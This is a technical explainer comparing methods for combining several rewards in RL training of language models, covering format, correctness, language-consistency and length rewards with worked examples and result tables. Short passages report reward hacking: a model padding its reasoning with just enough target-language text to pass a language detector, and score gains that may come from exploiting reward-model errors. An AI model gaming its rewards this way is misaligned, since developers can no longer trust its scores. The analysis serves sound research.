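In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adjust the rewards during training. One of their methods multiplies all rewards by a larger factor after the model extends the Pareto front. Standard GRPO cancels any factor common to a whole group, so this method can have an effect only in algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Their other method uses gradients to estimate how much learning each reward helps overall, and adjusts each reward's weight accordingly.

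Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights can't reach every point on a Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. None dominates another, but no fixed weights would select the third. However, a policy that chose at random between the first two would average (0.5, 0.5), better than the third on both rewards. The limitation therefore matters only where the network can't learn such a mixture.

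A developer can also limit where in the response each reward applies. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve a maths problem and estimate their own uncertainty. Each reward has a separate advantage, which affects only the tokens in that reward's block of text. Because a later block depends on what came before, the method compares it with later blocks from rollouts that had the same intermediate outcome.

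### Dropping rollouts on which rewards disagree

Under GDPO, a rollout's positive and negative advantages can still cancel when added. GD2PO leaves such rollouts out of the update. Its simpler rule drops any rollout whose advantages have opposite signs. The other rule measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|w_1 A_1 + \dots + w_n A_n|}{|w_1 A_1| + \dots + |w_n A_n|}$$

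This signal-to-noise ratio is 1 if all the advantages agree and 0 if they cancel completely. GD2PO keeps a rollout only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, often 0.8. At 0.8, the advantages in one direction must add up to more than nine times those in the other.

The correct answer with the wrong format has advantages of +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for format, so its ratio is 2.78/4.72 = 0.59. The sign rule and a threshold of 0.8 both drop it, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps it. Dropping it prevents the format reward from discouraging a correct answer.

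But the eight wrong answers in the right format have advantages of −0.97 and +0.25, and their ratio is also 0.59. The sign rule drops them too, leaving only the seven complete successes. These all have positive advantages, so the update contains no example of what to avoid. GD2PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the share of rollouts it kept, here 7/16, on the grounds that prompts with many conflicts provide weaker evidence.

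GPDPO, which Xu and colleagues propose, recovers some of the lost information. It keeps the filter but also forms pairs in which one response dominates the other and at least one was dropped. In this example, each of the seven successes dominates each of the nine dropped responses, which gives 63 pairs. An extra term in the training objective then makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This term requires no new rollouts or scores, and only the dropped responses contribute gradients to it. Ranking the pairs by total reward instead of dominance gave lower accuracy than the filter alone.

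Liu and colleagues tested GD2PO on API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark. The two-reward version rewarded correct calls and longer reasoning, and the three-reward version added a reward for format. The table gives the percentage of correct calls as a mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Model | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, sign rule | GD2PO, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.2 |
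| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2 | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 58.8 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 54.5 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 3.1 | 60.8 ± 2.6 | 61.0 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3 | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 3.0 |

The better version of GD2PO came first in all six rows, but it led the stronger of GRPO and GDPO by only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Each lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the winning version. The ratio rule did better with three rewards, perhaps because the sign rule then drops many rollouts whose rewards disagree only slightly. The largest differences are between GRPO and the other methods with three rewards. On Llama, GD2PO beat GRPO by 5.8 points, but GDPO alone beat GRPO by 3.8.

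Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Qwen3 models, with one run per method. GD2PO beat GDPO in three of four comparisons and was 0.8 points behind in the fourth. GPDPO was 0.8 to 2.5 points ahead of GD2PO, but differences of that size could come from chance.

Liu and colleagues averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness scores over three test sets. The sign rule raised the average from 5.76 under GDPO to 5.81 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 5.60 to 5.70 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the Qwen model, each of the two scores rose by about 0.1.

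### Reconciling gradients

A developer can also compute a separate gradient for each reward and then merge the gradients. Because a gradient is proportional to the advantages behind it, simply adding the gradients gives the same update as adding the advantages, except where clipping acts on them differently. Any benefit therefore has to come from changing the gradients before adding them.

ORPG does this in one of two ways, depending on the sign of the inner product. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

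$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

If one reward has priority, ORPG leaves that reward's gradient unchanged and projects only the other reward's gradient. Fang and colleagues use this version for maths, where correctness matters more than length.

Suppose the first gradient has length 4, the second has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. The table shows how fast each reward would initially change, computed as the inner product of its gradient with the merged update.

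| Merged update | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients added | +14 | −1 |
| Both gradients projected | +12 | +0.75 |
| First reward has priority | +16 | −1.25 |
| Second reward has priority | +10 | +1 |

Plain addition lowers the second reward because the first gradient is much longer than the second. Projecting both gradients makes both rewards rise. Giving the first reward priority protects it fully, but makes the second fall even faster than plain addition does.

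If the gradients are compatible, there is nothing to project, but the longer one can still dominate the sum. ORPG therefore computes a more balanced direction, in which it divides each gradient by the square root of its length:

$$v = \frac{g_1}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|}} + \frac{g_2}{\sqrt{\|g_2\|}}$$

The rule stretches the balanced direction $v$ to the length of the plain sum and mixes the two, giving $v$ a share equal to a quarter of the cosine. It then rescales the result to the length of the plain sum, so only the direction of the update changes. For gradients with lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the share is 15%, and the ratio of the gradients' contributions changes from 4:1 to about 3.5:1.

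Fang and colleagues used each method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for helpfulness and safety. The scores below are averages over three test sets and three training runs.

| Update | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD2PO, sign rule | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate gradients, added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
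| Separate gradients, rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Most of the improvement came from the rule for compatible gradients. Removing it from the full method lowered usefulness by about 0.38 points and harmlessness by 0.19, while removing the conflict rule lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.05. In the version with projection alone, the gradients never conflicted, so its rule had no effect and its small lead over plain addition is due to chance.

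Only part of ORPG's lead comes from reconciling gradients. Plain addition already beat GDPO by 0.26 points on harmlessness, more than half of the full method's lead. Unlike GDPO, it put both rewards' advantages on a common scale instead of normalising each by its own spread, and it clipped each reward's objective separately. The gain in usefulness came almost entirely from rebalancing, which is surprising because the rule changes each update so little. So far, this has been tested on only one model and one pair of scorers. Fang and colleagues did vary the rule's two constants, and all five settings beat GRPO, GDPO and GD2PO on both scores.

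The table also weakens the case for GD2PO. It beat GDPO in its own paper's helpfulness and safety tests, but not here, where it scored slightly lower on usefulness and slightly higher on harmlessness.

In both papers, the reward models that trained the policies also scored the final responses. Higher scores therefore show that a method is better at optimizing for those reward models, and some of the gain may come from exploiting their errors. MO-GRPO's translation test is less exposed to this problem because its judge was not used in training.

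ORPG also needs a full gradient for each reward on every small batch, and Fang and colleagues have implemented it for only two rewards.

### Training separate policies and combining them

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, postpone the merging until the model chooses its next token. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns what responses look like when they fail on any reward. It then combines them:

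$$\pi(y) \propto \frac{\pi_1(y)^{\alpha_1} \cdots \pi_n(y)^{\alpha_n}}{\pi_{-}(y)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n - \gamma = 1$$

The formula follows from the exponential tilt. If each positive policy is the original policy tilted towards one reward, multiplying these policies gives a policy tilted towards a weighted sum of the rewards. Dividing by the negative policy tilts the result away from failures.

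In practice, PRISM combines the policies one token at a time, by adding their logits (the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities) with these weights. Suppose that, of two possible next tokens, the first has a logit 2 higher than the second under the correctness policy, 1 lower under the brevity policy and 1 higher under the negative policy. With weights of 0.55 for each positive policy and 0.1 for the negative one, which is subtracted, the first token's combined logit is 0.55 × 2 − 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 higher, giving it a probability of 61%. Changing the positive weights to 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity raises that probability to 77% without any retraining. Combining the policies token by token only approximates the formula, which applies to whole responses.

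Storing several complete models would take a lot of memory, so PRISM uses one shared network and gives each policy its own short prefix of learned numbers. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, but training any positive policy also updates the shared network. Conflicting rewards can therefore still push the same parameters in different directions, although the separate prefixes may reduce some of this conflict.

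On a tool-calling benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model got 53.5% of calls right when trained with PRISM and 52.1% when trained with GDPO. Under a second way of scoring the same calls, PRISM got 36.2% and GDPO got 36.4%. Replacing PRISM's separate positive policies with a shared one lowered its 53.5% to 52.6%. PRISM also had the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores on all three test sets, with averages 0.04 to 0.15 points above the best alternative.

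PRISM's largest gain came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the smallest DeepSeek model, and most of it was in format. 81% of PRISM's responses had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, and its accuracy was 33%, compared with at most 31%.

Liang and colleagues also varied the policies' weights after training on correctness, format and longer reasoning. Each of the three results was best when its own policy had the largest weight. To allow this adjustment, the network has to process every token once for each positive policy and once for the negative one, so three rewards require four times the computation per token, both in training and whenever someone uses the model.

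## Format rewards and correct answers

Learning the required format usually raises a model's score for correct answers, because a verifier can reward only answers it can extract. If the verifier checks only the text inside a box and the model writes its answer in an ordinary sentence, the outcome reward is 0 even when the answer is right.

### How much of the gain is format

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, rewarding it only when it gave the right number in the right wrapper. On one word problem, the untrained model worked out the correct answer, 7, but scored nothing because it left off the wrapper. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

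| Model | Correct answers, ignoring format | Responses with the wrapper | Correct answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Trained | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The last column is roughly the product of the other two. Credited accuracy more than tripled, while accuracy regardless of format rose by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Du and colleagues also found patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, most of them associated with arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised its credited accuracy to 19.2%, so format alone could account for the gain.

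The covariance rule shows when the two rewards help each other. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability $c$ and uses the right format with probability $f$, independently. The outcome reward is 1 only if both happen, so its covariance with the format reward is

$$cf - cf \cdot f = cf(1-f)$$

With $c$ at 30%, the covariance is 0.027 when 10% of responses have the right format, 0.075 when half do and 0.006 when 98% do.

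Covariance is symmetric, so the outcome reward can also teach the format without a separate format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, and rewarded only correct answers inside the required markers. The model quickly learned to use the markers, but the prompt already made well-formatted responses very likely.

A separate format reward is more useful when credited answers are rare. If every problem were equally hard for Du and colleagues' untrained model, about 34% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a credited answer and about 54% would contain a response with the wrapper, so more groups would provide a training signal. *DeepDive* (2025) tested a format reward on an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. The agent's score stayed near 8 throughout training without the reward and was about 2 points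 higher with it. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), removing the format reward from a multilingual version of GRPO lowered average accuracy on school maths problems from 75.9% to 71.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

How much a model can gain from a format reward depends on the formats it already knows. According to *R³L* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when they had to put their answers between tags instead of in the box they had learned to use. A Llama model scored almost the same with either format.

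### Why the help ends

Once nearly every response has the right format, the format reward can't raise the outcome reward much further. After Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, the share of responses with the wrapper had risen from the untrained model's 10.8% to 98.3%, accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, and credited accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting alone would have brought credited accuracy to about 29%, so roughly a third of its gain required better answers. Formatting improved first, and reasoning improved more slowly.

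A format reward is also no help if the model can't solve the problems at all. When $c$ is zero, the covariance is zero at every value of $f$. All rollouts then have the same outcome reward, so only the format reward trains the model, and the model stops learning once the format is perfect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that people in online forums often complain about runs with a format reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of exactly zero. The total reward rises in such a run, so a developer who watches only the total may think the model is learning to solve problems. The guide also warns that the verifier may be at fault, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

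Some developers teach the format before reinforcement learning starts. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) left out the format reward because supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to put its answers in a box. But fine-tuning first can lower accuracy. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to call software tools, either starting directly from an instruction-tuned model or first fine-tuning it on 400 examples. For a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning first led to higher rewards during training but lower accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark (46.4% against 53.0%). With GRPO, the models that were fine-tuned first did worse at all four sizes and types tested. Qian and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the examples.

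### Correct tool calls in the wrong format

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues compared ways of merging the format and correctness rewards on the same tool-calling task. The format reward was 1 if the response contained all the required fields, including the model's reasoning, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and scored only the tool calls, with partial credit for the right tool, parameter names and values. The researchers trained the models for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the trained models' results over five runs.

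| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO, which normalises each reward separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Models could make correct calls without following the full format, even though format and accuracy seem at first to rise together. The version of GRPO without the division never produced the right format, yet its accuracy was only 0.9 points below that of standard GRPO. Even the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct far more often than it was properly formatted. A program must still be able to read the call itself, but it doesn't need the reasoning and the other fields to be in the right order.

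The two rewards were nearly independent in this task, and both rose because training rewarded both. GDPO also changed how strongly the correctness reward affected each update, so its higher accuracy isn't evidence that better formatting helped. On the larger model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's, but its share of correctly formatted responses was only 0.6 points higher.

The failure to learn the format probably comes from the different ranges of the two rewards. Suppose one rollout in a group of four has the right format and the four calls are equally good. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the well-formatted rollout gets an advantage of 0.75. If instead one call is perfect and three are completely wrong, the perfect one gets 4.5, six times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages 1.5, so groups that differ only in format have much more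 influence on training.

Giving the format reward more weight can reduce accuracy. Qian and colleagues narrowed the correctness reward's range to between −1 and 1, so that its maximum equalled the format reward's. Accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.5% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 53.0% to 51.8% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 44.1% to 42.5% on a Llama model. (Their scores are generally higher than those in the table, so only differences within each study are comparable.) The smallest model still handled ordinary calls well. Its main loss was in recognising when no available tool was suitable, where accuracy fell from 56.4% to 16.4%.

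The format reward rose mostly in the first 30 steps, so Qian and colleagues also tried emphasising format during those steps and correctness afterwards. This abrupt switch lowered accuracy on all three models. A gradual shift did better, changing accuracy by −0.5, +0.8 and +2.8 points compared with fixed weights. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

### Code that runs but fails its tests

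To be correct, a program must also run without errors. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 coding problems, first with rewards for the share of tests passed and for short correct solutions. They then added a reward for code that compiles and runs without errors. The table shows the results without and with this reward.

| Benchmark | Programs with errors, GRPO | Tests passed, GRPO | Programs with errors, GDPO | Tests passed, GDPO |
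|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 25.0% → 20.3% | 67.2% → 68.1% | 23.5% → 18.8% | 68.3% → 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 14.1% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% | 65.8% → 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 7.0% → 2.5% | 68.1% → 69.5% | 5.6% → 1.8% | 71.2% → 69.4% |
| Taco | 37.7% → 30.0% | 45.1% → 44.4% | 36.2% → 28.0% | 48.4% → 45.1% |

Errors fell in every comparison. The pass rate rose on three of the four benchmarks with GRPO but fell slightly or moderately on all four with GDPO.

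The overall pass rate is the share of programs that run multiplied by the pass rate among those programs, so a loss in the second can cancel a gain in the first. On CodeContests, GDPO's share of running programs rose from 86.8% to 97.5%. If programs with errors pass no tests, the pass rate among the rest fell from 75.8% to 67.3%. These two rates are approximate, because a program that crashes on one test may pass others. If the rate had stayed at 75.8%, the overall pass rate would have risen to about 74%.

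The exponential tilt predicts this, because it makes all running programs more likely in the same proportion. A real network can learn to avoid errors without learning to solve more problems. For example, it might catch every error and print a default value, which turns a crash into a wrong answer. The added reward also takes up part of each update. With three equally weighted rewards in GDPO, the pass rate accounts for a third of the total weight instead of half.

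### Strict rules and weak models

A format reward can conflict with correctness if the format is stricter than the verifier needs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward based only on correctness with one that also gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer. With the penalty, the base model Llama-3.1-8B produced longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy still fell late in training and its reasoning became much shorter.

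Zeng and colleagues attribute this to lost exploration, since the penalty discourages correct solutions that lack a box. Suppose a weak model produces one correct answer without a box, one wrong answer with a box and two wrong answers without a box. If a wrong boxed answer scores 0, the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Correctness only | With the format penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | +1.5 | −0.5 |
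| Wrong, boxed | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, no box (each of two) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The penalty makes the model less likely to repeat its only correct solution and more likely to repeat a wrong one. This explains the risk for models that rarely use the required format, but it doesn't explain the late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B, which already used that format.

More recent work has found similar problems with other rules. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that one strict format rule led to early collapse and much lower accuracy. The rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. In the same paper, adding simple format rewards to the correctness reward often worked best on maths.

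Another strict design is gating, which gives one reward only when another has reached a threshold. *R3S* (2026) gives a correct answer a reward of 1 only if the response also passes checks for format, language and repetition. A wrong answer that passes them gets 0.1, and any response that fails a check gets 0. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scores below a wrong answer in the right one. If only one response in a group of four passes the checks, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.5 whether its answer is right or wrong, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gating is less risky once the model usually passes the checks.

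### Keeping the reasoning in one language

The language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1* also concerns the form of a response, but an answer can be correct without consistent language. A verifier can check a number or run a program whatever language the reasoning is in. DeepSeek-AI tested the reward separately on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language consistent throughout training, while performance was about the same on maths and slightly worse on coding.

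The conflict can be larger when the model must reason in a language it handles less well. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Without the consistency reward, its accuracy improved, but it answered every question in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews earlier studies that used prompts, not rewards, to control the reasoning language. In those studies, controlling the language lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks, especially in languages with little training data, but helped on questions about particular cultures.

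Mixing languages may be useful. In *x1* (2026), responses that mixed languages more than before had a net benefit of 0.26% on a multilingual maths benchmark, compared with 0.21% for those that mixed them less. The difference is tiny and doesn't establish that the mixing caused the benefit.

A model can also earn a consistency reward without reasoning in the required language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined the model from *Think Natively*, which was trained using an automatic detector that passed or failed each response for language. A second reward came from a stronger model that judged how well the reasoning matched an English version. The trained model often wrote reasoning full of English and Chinese, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. DeepSeek-AI's reward is harder to satisfy this way because every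 foreign word lowers it.

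## Length penalties and correct answers

A length penalty tends to raise accuracy on a problem if the model's correct attempts are short more often than its wrong ones, and to lower it in the opposite case. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability $c$, and stays within a length limit with probability $a$ if it is correct and $b$ if it is wrong. The covariance between correctness and brevity is then

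$$c(1-c)(a-b)$$

Only $a-b$ can change the sign. It is positive when wrong responses ramble and negative when a correct solution needs long working.

### Rambling answers and hard problems

Wrong responses are often much longer than correct ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, counted the reasoning steps that DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote on AIME 2024. Correct responses averaged 245 steps (roughly 8,000 tokens), and wrong ones averaged 736 (roughly 25,000 tokens). The wrong ones also contained four times as many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

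These averages pool problems of different difficulty, though, which can hide a conflict on the hard ones. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, and 90% of its correct attempts are short, compared with 50% of its wrong ones. It solves a hard problem 30% of the time, and 10% of its correct attempts are short, compared with 30% of its wrong ones, because it sometimes gives up early. The covariance between being correct and being short is +0.036 on the easy problem and −0.042 on the hard one, but pooling equal numbers of responses to each gives +0.09.

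Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found signs of both effects in one benchmark. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a bonus for short correct answers and tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, responses became 79% shorter and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the middle three levels, accuracy rose by about a point each. On the hardest, responses became 53% shorter and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Each change in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but the pattern fits a separate experiment. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, cut off a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses at 8,192 tokens during training. More than 75% of its AIME responses had previously exceeded that limit, compared with 15%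 on MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on AIME and 2.1 on MATH-500.

The effect also depends on how long the responses already are. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of many strengths in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. In maths and coding, accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME with a penalty that kept responses to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, when responses were more than 12,000 tokens long.

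Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem to explain the peak. As responses got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual responses gave a different answer more often. A developer who takes a majority vote over many responses may therefore want longer ones than a developer who uses a single response.

A length penalty can easily shorten reasoning past the point where accuracy is highest. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models on decisions instead of maths, and found that a soft budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy on paired test questions to 52.9%.

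### A 4,000-token limit

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems for 500 steps. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Correctness dipped while the length reward saturated, which took about 100 steps. It then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO the smallest model's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and its longest responses grew longer.

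The table shows results before and after training with GDPO. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | AMC accuracy | AMC over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% → 29.4% | 91.5% → 6.5% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 67.5% → 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% → 53.1% | 85.6% → 0.2% | 82.9% → 84.0% | 57.2% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% → 56.9% | 71.3% → 0.1% | 84.5% → 84.3% | 33.9% → 0.1% |

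Much of the smallest model's original response length was unnecessary. Before training, at most 8.5% of its AIME responses were within the length limit, whether correct or not. After training, at least 22.9% were both within the limit and correct.

Qwen3-4B lost 6.8 points on AIME and almost nothing on AMC. The hardest problems may need the most working, but that alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had even more long responses on AIME, lost only 2.3 points. Qwen3-4B may have had less to gain from further training on correctness, so less of its loss from the length limit would have been offset.

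The experiment can't settle this because it has no run with the correctness reward alone. Training also cut off every response at 8,000 tokens, which may account for some of the shortening. In the experiment with a cut-off of 8,192 tokens, the cut-off alone reduced the average AIME response from 15,956 tokens to 4,465.

Lee and colleagues compared training with and without a length bonus. When rewarded only for correctness and format, their model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 4,091 tokens per response. With the length bonus added, it scored 88.4% and used 2,134 tokens. The bonus roughly halved response length with no clear loss of accuracy.

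### Lowering the weight or gating the reward

The obvious way to protect correctness is to give the length reward less weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with GDPO on DeepSeek-R1-7B. They also tried gating, which let only correct responses earn the length reward. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the length limit.

| Length weight | Accuracy, ungated | Over limit, ungated | Accuracy, gated | Over limit, gated |
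|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without gating, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that staying short is so much easier than being right that the model maximizes the length reward at almost any weight. A lower weight reduces the incentive to be brief but doesn't reverse it. When all attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, the model can learn only from length, and over 500 steps even a weak incentive has time to take effect.

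Gating changes which responses training favours. Suppose a group has one response of each kind.

| Response | GDPO advantage, ungated | GDPO advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.73 | +2.37 |
| Correct and long | 0 | +0.37 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −1.37 |
| Wrong and long | −1.73 | −1.37 |

(These are the values before batch normalisation.) With the gate, the covariance between the length reward and correctness becomes $ca(1-c)$, which can't be negative. The direction of the gate matters. This one withholds the easier reward, for length, until the model has earned the harder one, for correctness, whereas the format rule in *R3S* withheld the reward for a correct answer until the format was right.

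Gating gave higher AIME accuracy at all four weights, and did so with GRPO as well. At a weight of 1.0, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 68.0% for the untrained model, 68.8% without gating and 70.4% with it. Part of the gain came from allowing longer responses, so gating also relaxed the length limit. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gap between 53.1% and 57.7% amounts to one or two problems. The agreement across all eight comparisons is therefore better evidence than any single comparison.

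Liu and colleagues also conclude that the weight has a more predictable effect once the reward is gated. This was true with GRPO, where the share of AIME responses over the limit rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell, but with GDPO the share jumped at the first reduction and then barely changed.

### Penalties that reach wrong answers

Training can collapse when a length reward changes with every token and also applies to wrong answers. Lee and colleagues saw this in all eight runs with such a reward, but in only one run in six when they scored only correct answers for length or used a pass-or-fail limit. In one of the eight, a penalty that rose to 0.3 at the maximum length cut MATH-500 accuracy from 88.8% to 68.0% and the average response from 5,553 tokens to 561. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also found that explicit length penalties led to truncated, incorrect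 outputs.

The likely cause is that GRPO's normalisation cancels the low weight on length when every attempt at a problem fails. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.75, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to write that the length advantages can grow without limit as the lengths converge. But the advantages don't shrink either, so the pressure towards shorter responses continues at any length. A pass-or-fail limit stops favouring shorter responses once every response is within it, which may be why GDPO's ungated reward did not cause a collapse.

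Training collapsed even with a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers. That result is harder to interpret because the formula printed for these runs would reward longer wrong answers, while the paper's analysis assumes it penalizes them.

Giving the length bonus only to correct answers is safer, but training can still fail. The bonus still favours the shortest correct solution, so the model can keep shortening its responses until its reasoning fails. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens per response and 59.6% with 591. Lee and colleagues therefore added a controller that increases the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more. This version scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, but they tested it on only one small model.

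### A second comparison of the update rules

Fang and colleagues also tested ORPG, which merges a separate gradient for each reward, on maths with a 4,000-token limit. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps, with three runs per method, and averaged accuracy over the same five benchmarks. They scored every response at up to 8,192 tokens, and again as if it had stopped at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy at 2,048 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 | Average length at 8,192 |
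|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.76% | 53.66% | 65.52% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.09% | 60.40% | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.94% | 59.00% | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| GD2PO | 52.31% | 59.84% | 60.26% | 1,456 |
| ORPG | 47.04% | 59.00% | 66.66% | 2,554 |

With the full 8,192 tokens, ORPG was 1.14 points more accurate than the untrained model, and its responses were 19.3% shorter. The other three methods shortened responses by half or more but lost 4.8 to 6.2 points of accuracy. When limited to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, however, all three were more accurate than the untrained model and at least as accurate as ORPG.

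GRPO was the most accurate of the three at 8,192 tokens, so GDPO's lead over it did not reappear. GDPO was 1.3 points behind, which is more than the variation between runs, though it wrote the shortest responses and was slightly ahead at 2,048 tokens. In the GDPO paper, its average lead over GRPO was 3.2 points on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B but only about 0.3 on Qwen3-4B, so there was little to reproduce on this model. The shorter training may also have mattered, because in the GDPO experiments the length reward had just saturated around step 100 and correctness had not yet recovered.

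Most of ORPG's lead seems to come from how it scores length. The other three methods rewarded any short response, while ORPG compared lengths only among the correct responses to each problem. With that rule, adding the two gradients gave 66.04% accuracy and an average length of 2,400 tokens. ORPG's rules for reconciling gradients raised accuracy by only 0.6 points and average length by about 155 tokens.

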